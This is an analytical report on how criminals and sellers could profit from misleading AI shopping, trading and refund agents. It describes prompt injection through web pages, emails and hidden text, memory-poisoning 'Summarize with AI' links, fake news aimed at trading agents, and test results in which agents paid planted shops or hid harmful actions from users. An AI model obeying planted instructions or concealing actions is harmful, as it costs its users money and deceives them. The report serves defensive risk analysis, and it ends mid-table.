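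Meta's own expectation is also ambitious. Zuckerberg said Muse would eventually earn more per user than the several hundred dollars a year that Meta's apps earn from each American. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee on sales that Muse helps complete. At a hypothetical 5% fee, each user would have to buy $6,000 of goods a year through Muse for Meta to earn $300 from them. Some of the money may come from subscriptions instead.

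### What limits the loss per victim

An agent's usual purchases show how much a thief could take without the amount looking odd. According to Huxiu, agents' orders averaged $509 for travel, $250 for physical goods and $119 for restaurants and food. People seem to use agents for the purchases that take the most research, which tend to be expensive. A false charge of $200 would stand out less among these purchases than among the ones people make without an agent.

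User confirmation is the main protection. The user approves every purchase a Dot makes, according to *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026). In the US a Dot can check out through ChatGPT Wallet, so software outside the language model can hold the payment until the user agrees. A user who sees the price may also refuse large sums, so confirmation can lower g as well as the chance of success.

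A Dot can also fill in saved logins if the user permits it, and many shops keep a customer's card on file, so a click on "buy" there might not go through the wallet. Unless OpenAI has some other check, the agent would then ask for the user's approval only if it recognised the click as a purchase, and an attacker could try to prevent that with planted text.

Spending limits cap g directly, but a useful limit has to allow the purchases people want to make. Muse's average purchase was over $200 in October, and Osmonbekov reports that Meta had to ask Stripe, which processes its payments, to raise credit limits in the first week. A $50 limit would protect people well but make the agent nearly useless for shopping. A limit that allows an average trip would let a thief steal more than $500.

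Some payment systems also replace the card number with a token, a code that works only under set conditions. If the token is valid at one merchant for one amount, a thief who copies it can't spend it elsewhere or charge more. This would prevent the attack Visa described, in which the thief reuses the card details after the agent has paid. It doesn't help when the merchant named in the token is the thief. An agent that types a card number into an ordinary checkout page lacks this protection unless its maker gives it a single-use number with a spending limit.

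Finally, a payment can be reversed. A cardholder can dispute it, and the card's issuer can then take the money back through the merchant's bank, sometimes weeks later. This does not change g but reduces k, the share the attacker keeps. Transfers from a bank account are usually harder to recall. Сизов (2026) reports in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*, a Ukrainian account of Meta's earnings call, that Muse uses Plaid, a company that links payment apps to bank accounts, for agents' purchases.

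For shopping, a realistic ceiling on g is between $200 and $500 per victim. An agent that can move money from a bank account or a cryptocurrency wallet has a much higher ceiling, which may be the whole balance if the account has no transfer limit.

### Who pays when an agent pays a fraudster

In September 2026, six major banks warned that AI shopping agents could create new fraud, privacy and payment risks (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Six Banks Warn AI Shopping Agents Could Create New Fraud Risks*). Banks have a financial interest here, because existing rules often make them refund customers.

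American law caps a credit-card holder's loss from unauthorised use at $50, and the cardholder can also dispute a charge for goods that never arrived. If the merchant has vanished, the merchant's bank usually bears the loss. So a person whose agent uses a credit card to buy a watch from a fake shop has a good chance of a refund, just as if they had bought it themselves.

Protection for debit cards and bank transfers is less clear, because the main American rule, Regulation E, wasn't designed for software that a stranger can trick into paying. The rule protects customers against transfers they did not authorise. But it excludes transfers by a person to whom the customer gave a means of access, such as a card or password, until the customer tells the bank to stop them. A bank could argue that connecting an agent to an account gives it that access. The customer could reply that software isn't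 a person, and that the thief who planted the instructions never had permission.

British rules are more generous to people tricked into making a bank transfer. Since October 2024, payment firms have had to reimburse most of them, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving firms splitting the cost. A court or regulator would still have to decide whether the rules cover a customer whose AI agent was tricked.

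Who bears the loss from a theft affects how many agents a thief can rob. Banks that have to refund fraudulent payments will be more likely to decline an agent's payment to an unfamiliar shop. If customers bear the loss, some will stop letting agents buy, and banks will have less reason to check payments. Meta's planned fee gives it a reason to keep purchases quick, since every extra confirmation loses some sales, although a wave of thefts would probably cost it more than those lost sales.

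### From a billion users to agents that pay unasked

The published user figures don't show how many people let an agent pay without approval. The table gives a rough estimate for December 2026. Of its figures, only the number of people with an agent is based even partly on a count of agents.

| Group | People | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Use a chatbot every week | 1 billion | Guess, from ChatGPT's 800 million in October 2025 |
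| Have an assistant that reads the live web | 500 million | Guess: half of chatbot users |
| Have set up a personal agent | 20 million | 10 million Muse accounts by October; the rest is a guess |
| Use it weekly in logged-in accounts | 6 million | Guess: three in ten of those who set one up |
| Let it pay, with or without approval | 2 million | Guess: one in three weekly users |
| Let it pay unasked | 100,000 | Guess: one in 20 of those who let it pay |

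If the last three guesses were all wrong by a factor of three in the same direction, the number of agents that can pay unasked would be about 4,000 or 2.7 million. Errors in different directions would partly cancel, so the true number is probably nearer the middle. The estimate that 2 million agents can pay at all is consistent with the Black Friday orders, because it implies that between 1% and 27% of those agents bought something that day.

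An attacker needs many users, and it also needs their agents to visit its pages. If each of the 2 million agents that can make payments opened 20 unfamiliar pages a week, they would make 40 million weekly visits. A criminal whose pages received one in every 100,000 of those visits would get 400 a week and need about six months to reach the 10,000 visits in the break-even example. A seller trying to influence recommendations can target the 500 million people whose assistants read the web.

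The total that thieves could take is small for now. Taking $200 once from each of the 100,000 agents that pay without asking for approval would yield $20 million before any reversals. If users of one in 20 of the other 1.9 million agents approved a bad purchase, as in the break-even example, the total would rise to $39 million. That is less than the $61 million a year that Herley and Florêncio estimated for American phishing in 2008.

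## How can a misled agent be turned into money?

An attacker who misleads an agent still needs a way to cash out. The table lists six.

| Method | Who pays | How the attacker collects | What limits the sum | Can anyone reverse the payment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning recommendations | The buyer; rivals lose the sale | An ordinary sale | The profit on the product | Rarely, since the buyer gets the goods |
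| Fake shops | The buyer, or the shop's bank after a dispute | Card payments, stolen card details | The size of a normal order | Often, if the buyer paid by card |
| Direct payments | The user or a bank | A merchant account, gift cards or a cryptocurrency wallet | Spending limits and balances | Usually for cards, almost never for cryptocurrency |
| Stolen accounts | The criminal who buys them, then the owner or a bank | Sale to other criminals | Low resale prices | The owner can lock the account, but the seller keeps the money |
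| Refunds and discounts | The merchant | A refund, or resale of cheap goods | What the merchant's agent may grant | The merchant can cancel an order or block the customer |
| Trading agents' orders | Other traders and sometimes the agent's owner | The attacker's own brokerage account | How far the orders move the price | Rarely, but regulators can go after the profit |

### Winning recommendations

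Suppose an agent buys a kettle from one shop instead of another because of text the first shop wrote for AI agents to read. The shop makes its usual profit on the sale, so it needs no further step to turn the attack into money. The user ordered a kettle and got one, so they have little reason to dispute the payment. The rival shop has lost a sale, and the user may have a worse or more expensive kettle than the agent would otherwise have chosen, but neither is likely to find out.

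In *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility* (2024), Aounon Kumar and Himabindu Lakkaraju gave an early demonstration that text could win such a sale. They asked a language model to recommend a coffee machine from a catalogue of invented ones, then used a program to find a string of text that would push one machine to the top when added to its page. This worked for a machine the model seldom recommended and for one that usually came second. But few sellers have the skill to tune text to a model in this way.

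Ordinary product details also have a large effect. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop that displayed eight products copied from Amazon and had three models each choose one to buy. They varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels at random, so they could measure how much each change affected the choice. They described the results with a standard model from economics, in which each product j has a score U, and

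chance of choosing j = e^(U of j) / (sum of e^U over all eight products)

Adding b to a product's score multiplies its odds of being chosen by e^b. With Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" label from the shop added 1.06, which multiplies the odds by 2.9 and raises a 10% chance of being chosen to 24%. The same label raised the 10% chance to 20% with GPT-4.1 and to 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Price is part of the same score, so we can calculate how much more a seller could charge after an improvement without losing any sales. The table shows these amounts, calculated from Allouah and colleagues' estimates.

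| Improvement | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" label | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Move from the bottom row to the top row | 113% | 91% | 17% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | 35% | 67% | 28% |
| Twice as many reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |

A seller can't give itself the shop's label, but it can fake reviews. Which?'s *5 ways AI is being misused to fuel online shopping scams* warns that fraudsters already use AI to write thousands of fake reviews. These should sway AI shoppers even if they contain no hidden instructions.

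The agents were also less likely to buy a product when it was labelled "Sponsored". A 10% chance of selection fell to between 8% and 9%. This gives sellers a reason to advertise without the label.

Allouah and colleagues then tried a lawful method. They picked one product in each category and had a second model rewrite its description to appeal to the AI shopper, without inventing features. They ran 200 purchases before the change and 200 after. The product's share of purchases rose on average by 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. The effect was not statistically significant in three quarters of the cases, but in a few it was very large, up to 23.6 points for a phone cover. Rewriting a description costs almost nothing, so a seller can try several versions and keep the best.

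The experiment left out much of real shopping. The agents saw only one page of results and weren't told what the buyer liked. A seller's gains may also be short-lived. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the agent favoured different products and preferred the top row instead of the bottom. A seller who had tuned its pages to the preview would have had to start again.

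Sellers will have agents too. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market where up to 100 customers' agents dealt with the agents of up to 300 businesses. Some restaurants made up awards or customer reviews, spread scare stories about their rivals' hygiene, or planted instructions in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of these tactics, but when the customers' agents ran on GPT-4o, planted instructions diverted every payment to the restaurants that used them.

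The agents also chose badly when nobody was manipulating them. The researchers measured customers' gain as the value of a suitable meal minus its price. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, that gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses and tended to accept early offers, so a restaurant could win customers just by answering quickly.

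Some companies have already started trying to manipulate AI recommendations. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that some were putting "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking one opens the visitor's AI assistant with a request already typed in, which includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source along with the request for a summary. If the assistant stores that in its memory, one click can influence its answers for months.

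Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies. The companies worked in fields such as finance, health and legal services, and one sold security products. Free tools generate the buttons and links, and their makers advertise them as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs" (SEO is search engine optimization). The researchers probably missed many requests because they looked only at links in emails. But they counted attempts and did not measure whether these led to extra sales. The effect varied between assistants, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce some of the behaviour it had seen earlier.

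### Fake shops

A fake shop takes payment and sends nothing or something worthless. Criminals ran such shops for human customers long before AI agents existed, so they already know how to collect the money. CBS News' *Phishing campaigns target Black Friday shoppers* describes fake IKEA, Wayfair and The North Face websites that also stole buyers' personal and payment details. Buyers often noticed only when their order didn't arrive, which gave the thieves time to move the money.

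AI has made fake shops much cheaper to build. McCarty Carino (2026) reported that the security company Netcraft had identified 100,000 AI-generated websites impersonating almost 200 brands, or about 500 for each brand. With so many copies, visitors are the scarce resource. Criminals usually have to attract them through advertisements, spam or search results, but an AI assistant that recommends a fake shop sends them for free.

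CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026) warned just before Black Friday that agents often can't tell fake shops from real ones. According to Focal News' *AI Shopping Bots Can Be Fooled by Fake Online Stores* (2026), the data company Spokeo found 65 fake sites copying 60 brands.

The company Podqi measured how often assistants send people to such sites by asking ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity about 151 brands (Landymore, 2026, *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*). Its questions included where to buy a brand and whether the brand had regional websites. Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Some impersonated real retailers, some used the names of retailers that had closed, and some sold imitations.

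Of the answers that included a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% mentioned it without comment and only 9% warned against it. Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*, puts the total at 6,795 answers. If Podqi divided its questions equally among the three assistants, about one answer in 20 recommended a risky site. (Focal News gives a figure of more than 18%, but that covers "fraudulent or invalid" websites, so it may include dead links.)

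Results were worse for smaller brands and for questions about regional websites. If a small brand has no German website, for example, a fake one has no genuine competitor. Criminals can look for such gaps without knowing how any assistant works.

An agent that buys for its user can make a bad purchase as well as recommend one. Manic (2026), in *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, reported a test in which nine AI models made 6,156 shopping trips. The fake deal was obvious, but only Claude Opus never bought it. That 37% rate is far above the 1% in the break-even example, but the two aren't directly comparable, because in real life the agent would first have to find the shop, and many users would see the purchase before approving it.

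A buyer who paid by card can dispute the payment, so the criminal may lose much of the money. Sending a cheap imitation instead of nothing can reduce those losses. As an invented example, suppose each order is for 100 dollars. If the shop sends nothing and 80% of buyers get their money back, the criminal keeps 20 dollars per order on average. If it sends an imitation that costs 10 dollars and only 30% get their money back, the criminal keeps 60 dollars. The most profitable fake shop may therefore be one that delivers something.

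A fake shop built for people can also catch agents without extra work, so its owner doesn't have to wait for agents to become common.

### Direct payments

A thief can also try to get an agent to send money directly, without using a shop. Robb (2025), in *Scammers Are Targeting AI Agents*, imagines an agent that receives an email telling it to buy $2,000 of gift cards and send them to a stranger. A person would probably be suspicious, but the agent might comply. Scammers who target people already like gift cards because they can sell the codes within minutes. Robb does not report a case of this happening to an agent.

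To take card payments, the thief needs a merchant account with a payment company, which will check new merchants, often hold back some of their money for weeks, and close accounts that attract too many disputes. These controls make large thefts less attractive than they look.

Suppose 100 agents each pay a thief 200 dollars. If the payment company hands over the money at once, the thief can disappear with 20,000 dollars. If it holds the money until the disputes come in, and 90 of the 100 users dispute the charge, the thief keeps 2,000 dollars, pays the company 1,350 in fees at 15 dollars per dispute, and is left with 650. If each agent instead pays 10 dollars, and ten users notice and dispute the charge, the thief keeps 900 dollars, pays 150 in fees and is left with 750.

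These values are invented, but the example suggests that stealing twenty times as much per victim may earn a thief no more. A thief who wants to keep the merchant account would choose small charges that look ordinary. Users are also most likely to let their agents make small charges without asking.

Cryptocurrency removes most of these obstacles. Nobody has to approve the thief as a merchant, and no bank can reverse a payment, so k can be close to one. The planted pages that Zscaler found did ask for cryptocurrency. But an agent can only send cryptocurrency if its user has given it a wallet, and few shoppers have done so. The thief also has to turn the coins into ordinary money, often through an exchange that checks customers' identities.

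Most cryptocurrencies keep a public record of payments. Anyone who knows the wallet address on a planted page can look up how much the wallet has received. Researchers can therefore check whether these attacks earn anything, which they can't do with card payments.

### Selling stolen accounts

An agent that works in its user's accounts can be worth attacking even if it can't make purchases. It may have access to emails, addresses, saved card details or password-reset links. If planted text gets the agent to send these to an attacker, the attacker can sell them to other criminals. The attacker keeps the full sale price and leaves the buyers to turn the data into money.

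Passwords sell for little because buyers know how hard it is to cash out. At half a cent per dollar in the account, which fits the prices Herley cited, the password to an account with 1,000 dollars sells for 5 dollars. In the break-even example, 100 successes would bring in 500 dollars, which only covers the fixed cost.

Passwords stolen through agents would enter a market that rented password-stealing malware already keeps well supplied. An agent may also never see the user's passwords, because the browser is already logged in or a separate program fills them in. It can reach emails and documents more easily than passwords.

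Agents that work for companies are a better target. Robb cites Microsoft's figure that almost a quarter of a million organisations, including 90% of the Fortune 500, use Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents. A criminal who can read a company's email can learn whom it pays and when, then send a convincing invoice with a different bank account on it. One such invoice can be worth far more than thousands of shoppers' passwords. But the criminal has to research each company, so this attack doesn't scale the way planted web pages do. The criminal also still needs a money mule to receive the transfer.

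### Refunds from a merchant's own agent

Shops and airlines also use AI agents to answer customers and sometimes to grant refunds. Here the attacker is the customer, who types the misleading text straight into the conversation, which researchers call direct prompt injection. Unlike someone who plants text on a web page, the attacker doesn't have to wait for agents to visit.

Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, wrote 100 scripts in which customers try to get money or benefits they aren't entitled to, and tested them on five models in ten kinds of customer service. The most reliable technique was to split a forbidden request into parts that each looked harmless. Airline support was the easiest target, and DeepSeek v3.2 complied most often. Two of the five models also graded the replies, including their own.

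Each model wrote a single reply and had no tools, so no money moved. Ordinary software usually sits between a promise and a refund, and it can cap the amount or pass the case to a person. If a merchant's agent can refund up to 50 dollars, g is at most 50 dollars however persuasive the customer is.

A merchant can't always take back a promise, though. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia made the airline compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about its bereavement discount. A court would probably be less generous to someone who, unlike that passenger, had tricked the chatbot on purpose.

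Cashing out is easy because the refund goes to the attacker's own card, but the merchant then has the attacker's name, address and card number. Someone who wants many refunds needs many accounts, and usually has to place a real order with each one. People who already claim refunds for parcels that did arrive are the most likely to try it, because they have the accounts and know the merchants' rules. For them, an agent that grants refunds too easily only speeds up a fraud they already commit.

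Competitors might attack a merchant's agent too. Lee and Park (2026), in *Market Signal Injection*, simulated markets in which AI agents set the prices of two or three competing firms. They changed how one agent saw the market data, for example by adding a sentence about weak demand, but gave it no instructions. They scored the firms' profits on a scale where 0 is what the firms would earn under normal competition and 1 is what they would earn by fixing prices together. With one small model, Gemma 9B, a single gloomy sentence lowered the score from −0.15 to −3.8, so the firms together earned far less than under normal competition.

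The scale averages the profits of all the firms, so the rival who started this price war would probably lose money too, while customers would gain. A rival would rather push prices up, and with another small model, Llama 8B, changing the format of the numbers raised the average profit. But the rival would first need some control over the other firm's market data, perhaps by supplying it. Lee and Park don't show that anyone does this in real markets. Deleting the added sentence also stopped the attacks that relied on it.

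### Moving a trading agent's orders

In 2026 the American broker Robinhood began letting customers connect other companies' AI agents to their accounts to trade shares, and other brokers followed. These agents read the news, and anyone can post something that looks like news.

*Fake News, Real Crashes* tested how well that works, using 15 American stocks and about 10,000 trading decisions. Planted instructions changed the agent's decision only 14% of the time, because the agent kept to its trading rules. Invented news changed it 62% of the time, because those rules told the agent to act on news. A 30-word report that the company's chief executive had been arrested worked every time on all 15 stocks. In a follow-up test, the same claim never worked once the researchers removed either the official-sounding source or the urgent wording.

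GPT-5 changed its decision in 45% of tests with the strongest attacks, about as often as the older GPT-4o. A cautious trading policy helped more than switching to the newer model, cutting the attacks' average success rate from 70% to 28%.

Each agent in the study had 10,000 dollars and could borrow the same amount again, so a post that cost less than a cent could produce orders worth about 16,000 dollars. The agent's owner keeps the shares, so the attacker can profit only by buying before the agent does. The figure of about 10 dollars per agent is based on the researchers' estimate that one agent's order moves the price of a thinly traded share enough to be worth 5 to 20 dollars to the attacker. The attacker they describe could not collect that money, because he has no capital or brokerage account.

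The profit an attacker can make with a given amount of capital depends on how many agents trade the same share within a few seconds. Ten dollars on a 16,000-dollar order is a price rise of about 0.06%. If the agents' orders arrived one by one and the price fell back each time, an attacker who bought once would need 3.2 million dollars of shares to earn 2,000 dollars. If 200 agents bought at the same moment and each pushed the price up by another 0.06%, the price would rise by about 12%, and 16,000 dollars of shares would be enough. The same orders would hardly move the price of a large company's shares.

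The attacker would also have to sell before the price fell back, and pay the difference between buying and selling prices. The trades would go through a brokerage account, so a regulator could compare their timing with that of the false post. American regulators already treat false posts of this kind as market manipulation.

The victims, however, might not notice, and an owner whose agent made money on a false report is unlikely to complain. The researchers ran a longer campaign of optimistic false news on six stocks over two months. The agents' owners ended up 1,309 dollars richer on average than they would have been without it, mainly because one stock did very well. A campaign of bad news cost them 309 dollars on average.

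People who already spread false rumours to sell shares at a higher price could use this attack with little change to their methods. They have the capital, accounts and shares, and agents would be additional buyers. For anyone else, a fake shop is a better option, because this scheme needs thousands of dollars up front and leaves a record at a broker.

### Why sellers should come before thieves

Sellers can reach roughly 500 million people through the AI assistants those people use, while a thief could rob perhaps 2 million agents. Sellers also don't need a money mule or a false identity.

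Sellers also run less legal risk. CSO Online's *Companies are using 'Summarize with AI' to manipulate enterprise chatbots* (2026) called the technique that Microsoft found "currently legal but extremely sneaky". Other forms of recommendation manipulation range from lawful to criminal. Rewriting an honest description to suit AI readers is ordinary marketing. Hiding text to make an assistant prefer a brand is harder to classify, since laws against deceiving consumers might cover it. American rules have banned buying and selling fake reviews since October 2024. Copying another company's shop to take payments is fraud. A cautious company can gain sales using only the lawful methods.

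Search engine optimization developed in the same way. It began with websites that wanted more visitors, and within about four years an industry was selling them everything from clearer page titles to hidden text. The same agencies can now sell their existing customers help with AI assistants, and spread the cost of learning a new technique over all of them, so each pays very little of it.

But an AI assistant may name only one or two products, while a search page lists several results that the user can compare. First place is therefore worth more with an assistant, and fifth place may be worth nothing. The assistant's developer can try to remove hidden instructions, much as search engines came to penalize hidden text. Flattering descriptions are much harder to filter out, because honest sellers write them too.

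Sellers can't all gain by rewriting their product descriptions, because one seller's extra five points of the agent's purchases come from the others. Once every seller has done it, much of the advantage should disappear, though each still has to pay for the rewriting. Allouah and colleagues did not test several sellers doing it at once. If it works like phishing in Herley and Florêncio's model, the first sellers profit most. But a seller who gives it up loses sales to those who continue, so the practice is likely to last even when it is no longer very profitable for anyone.

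Thieves could also use the free tools that put a company's name into an assistant's memory, which would work just as well for a fake shop. Microsoft found only real businesses using them, but one of the requests promoted a web address that people could easily confuse with a well-known site. Microsoft also warned that an assistant that has learned to trust a site may trust the comments that strangers leave there. A criminal could then exploit the assistant's trust in the site by planting text in the comments.

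## What does a successful attack on an agent cost?

The money an attacker keeps from each success has to cover what that success cost. An attack that reaches N visits succeeds about Np times, so the cost per success is

c/p + F/(N × p)

Here c/p is the average cost of the visits needed for one success, and F/(Np) is one success's share of the fixed cost. In the invented example, a visit costs 1 cent and one in a hundred succeeds, so the visits cost 1 dollar per success. The fixed cost of 500 dollars, spread over 100 successes, adds 5 dollars. Each success costs 6 dollars in total and brings in 15 dollars.

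Because p divides both terms, an attack that works half as often costs twice as much per success. An attacker can raise p by spending more beforehand, for example on testing many versions of a text or hiring a skilled writer. The extra spending makes sense if it is less than N × gk × the increase in p. Raising p from 1% to 2% is worth 1,500 dollars with 10,000 visits but only 150 dollars with 1,000, so attackers with the most traffic have the most reason to improve their text.

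User approval limits how much an attacker can gain from better text. If only one user in twenty approves the payment, as in the example, even a text that misled every agent would raise p to only 5%, which would be worth $6,000 with 10,000 visits.

### Tools from 150 dollars a month

Criminals can buy tools for indirect prompt injection instead of writing the attacks themselves. In July 2026 Proofpoint reported that sellers on closed criminal forums were advertising such tools from about $150 a month. The tools generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with planted instructions. One hides the instructions in an email as white text on a white background. Another produced a PDF that looked like an ordinary non-disclosure agreement, and VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus programs, did not flag it. Proofpoint doubted that an agent would act on the instructions where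 that tool had placed them.

Emails and calendar invitations also avoid the shortage of visits, because the sender decides how many to send. Some calendars add an invitation before the recipient accepts it, so an agent that summarises the user's week will read it. The samples Proofpoint published were mostly meant to obtain files and passwords, not payments, so a buyer would still have to sell whatever the agent sent back.

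An attacker who earns 15 dollars per success needs ten successes a month to cover the subscription, or 30 if each success yields only a password that sells for 5 dollars. A price this low probably doesn't keep most criminals away, which fits Proofpoint's view that they have no incentive to change while attacks on people still work. Proofpoint expects more criminals to attack AI applications as these become more common.

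The advertised price understates the cost, though, because the buyer can't be sure the tool works. Proofpoint called the tools experimental and did not report how many people had bought one. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) describes a wider trade in AI tools for criminals that is full of short-lived brands and scams, where entry-level memberships cost a few dozen dollars and professional systems can cost thousands. The creator of WormGPT, an early chatbot for criminals, shut it down in August 2023, and the products that now use its name share no code with it. If only one injection tool in three worked, a buyer would spend 450 dollars on average to find one that did, and lose weeks on the others.

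### What a Russian market charged

Researchers know more about the older trade in exploits. For *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (2018), Allodi studied a prominent Russian criminal market after registering under a false identity in 2011. The market expelled its inactive members in 2013, after the Russian authorities arrested a leading member, and Allodi needed more than six months of activity on related forums to get back in. A newcomer may therefore have to spend months earning trust, as well as paying for the tool, before a first attack.

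Sellers offered exploits in three kinds of package. One was the exploit kit, a rented service that tries several software flaws on each visitor to a web page and infects those it can.

| Package | Number seen | Lowest price | Median | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit kit, three weeks' rent | 6 | $150 | $400 | $694 | $2,000 |
| Malware that includes an exploit | 6 | $420 | $1,250 | $1,735 | $4,000 |
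| Standalone exploit | 26 | $100 | $3,000 | $2,973 | $8,000 |

The cheapest kit cost about as much as the injection tools Proofpoint found. Half of the flaws in kits had been public for more than nine months when they first appeared in one, compared with two and a half months for standalone exploits. Yet advertisements for kits drew about ten times as many replies as those for standalone exploits. Buyers seem to have preferred older exploits that were cheap and easy to use.

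Allodi then checked the exploits against Symantec's records to see which ones criminals had used on a large scale. As a rule of thumb, doubling the price halved the odds of large-scale use, and doubling the number of replies to the advertisement doubled them. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Halving odds of 1 to 4 cuts the chance from 20% to 11%.)

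If the same rule held for agents, a 150-dollar injection tool would have twenty times the odds of wide use that a 3,000-dollar exploit has. But Allodi's data can't show that a low price causes wide use, because prices fell as exploits aged, and popular products may have attracted both more replies and more attacks. The comparison also covers flaws that were known to work. The data still give some reason to expect injection tools to spread quickly if they earn money. Criminals don't yet use them regularly, which suggests that price isn't the main obstacle.

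Kit sellers also kept their products up to date, typically adding a new exploit for the same company's software after six months, though the slowest took about two years. Few people sold kits, because buyers had to trust the seller to keep the service running. Buyers of an injection tool would need the same trust in its seller, and the tool might need more frequent updates, because the company that runs an agent can change it at any time.

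### When cheap labour makes small targets pay

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, by Nicholas Carlini and seven co-authors, offers a simple model of how language models change these costs:

value of an attack = profit per exploit × people affected − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

If the cost per visit is ignored, an attack makes money only when the number of people it affects, Np, exceeds its cost divided by the profit per person, gk. The paper estimates that an attacker who spends even 1,000 dollars up front needs at least several thousand users to expect any profit.

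Finding a flaw in a program with 10,000 users probably costs less than finding one in a program with ten million, but not a thousand times less. Attackers therefore concentrate on popular programs, even though these are the best defended, and this protects unpopular software.

Carlini and colleagues tested whether a model could lower the cost enough to change this. They downloaded 200 Chrome extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each and had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet look for flaws in the code. The model reported 54. The researchers checked each one by hand and found 19 real flaws, three of them serious. Running the model cost $270, or $90 per serious flaw, not counting the time spent checking.

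They concluded that this was still too expensive to be worthwhile for criminals. For comparison, the average reward for reporting a similar flaw through the platform HackerOne was 501 dollars, at companies with millions of users. But they expected costs to fall. GPT-4o mini was more than a hundred times cheaper than the original GPT-4 at its launch and better at finding passwords in emails. If each user of an extension were worth 10 cents to an attacker, the attacker would need 900 users to recover the 90 dollars spent finding a flaw, but only nine if finding it cost a hundredth as much.

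Models also make mistakes, but Carlini and colleagues argue that this hardly matters to a criminal. If 10% of the flaws a model finds don't exist, the criminal loses about 10% of the income. An honest company whose model failed that often might lose its customers.

The same reasoning applies to agents that few people use. Herley's calculations showed how much differences between agents protect victims if each group needs its own attack. Suppose someone charges 500 dollars to adapt an attack text to an obscure shopping agent. If the attacker earns 15 dollars per success, the attack needs 34 successes to break even. If a model does the work for 5 dollars, one success is enough.

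Models have become much better and cheaper since that paper appeared in May 2025. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Claude Haiku 5.5 costs less than before and is better at finding software flaws. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, that model had the strongest hacking abilities of any the company had released. Anthropic limits Mythos 5.1 to vetted customers, and the public version, Fable 5.1, blocks many requests that could help an attacker. Criminals can also steal access. Rapid7 describes a growing trade in stolen AI accounts and the keys that let software use a model. A criminal with a stolen key runs the model at the key owner's expense.

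### How attacks do in controlled tests

An attack's success rate depends greatly on whether the attacker has adapted it to the model. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards institute NIST, provides the clearest evidence. It describes tests of agents that ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests used AgentDojo, a collection of simulated offices, banks and travel services in which an agent does a task for its user and meets planted instructions along the way.

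The strongest attack included with AgentDojo worked 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against this particular model on some of the simulated office tasks and tested them on office tasks they had held back. The best one worked 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other simulated settings, so the attackers did not need to know exactly what the user would be doing.

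The 11% comes from a fixed test, which repeats a list of known attacks, while the 81% comes from an adaptive test, in which the attackers study the model and change their methods until something works. A developer can train a model to resist every attack on a fixed list and still leave it vulnerable to new ones. The fixed test better represents a criminal with a cheap tool, and the adaptive test better represents a skilled gang with time to experiment.

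Public competitions run adaptive tests on a much larger scale. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Indirect prompt injections, which are planted in content the agent reads, worked 27.1% of the time, and direct ones, typed into the conversation, worked 5.7% of the time. These rates must exclude many of the attempts, since only about 3.4% of all attempts succeeded. For attacks meant to make the agent take a forbidden action, the rates were 36.8% for indirect injections and 4.2% for direct ones. An attacker who isn't the agent's user can only use indirect injections, which were also more effective.

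In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) set attackers a harder task. In most scenarios, the agent had to carry out the harmful action and leave no sign of it in its reply to the user. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models were not reliably safer.

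The competition's prizes also give a rough price for finding an attack. They totalled 40,000 dollars, or about 15 cents per attempt and less than 5 dollars per success. At 15 cents per attempt, a working attack on Opus 4.5 cost about 30 dollars and one on Gemini 2.5 Pro less than 2 dollars. Criminals would probably pay more, because many participants must have worked for little or nothing, but they can use one good text many times.

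Unlike a real attacker, the participants could see the conversation before they wrote their text, and they knew exactly which action the agent had to take. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper limit for attacks that get a single turn with the agent.

### What the developers report

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures. VentureBeat noted that other companies did not break their results down by the kind of work the agent was doing, which can greatly affect how often attacks succeed. VentureBeat reported that one attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed on all 200 attempts in a coding test, while single attempts against an agent that operated a computer through its screen succeeded 17.8% of the time.

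The system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's July 2026 report on its tests of the model, compares Opus 5 with its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Some results are for the model alone, and others include the safeguards Anthropic adds to its products.

| Setting | Model | Model alone | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
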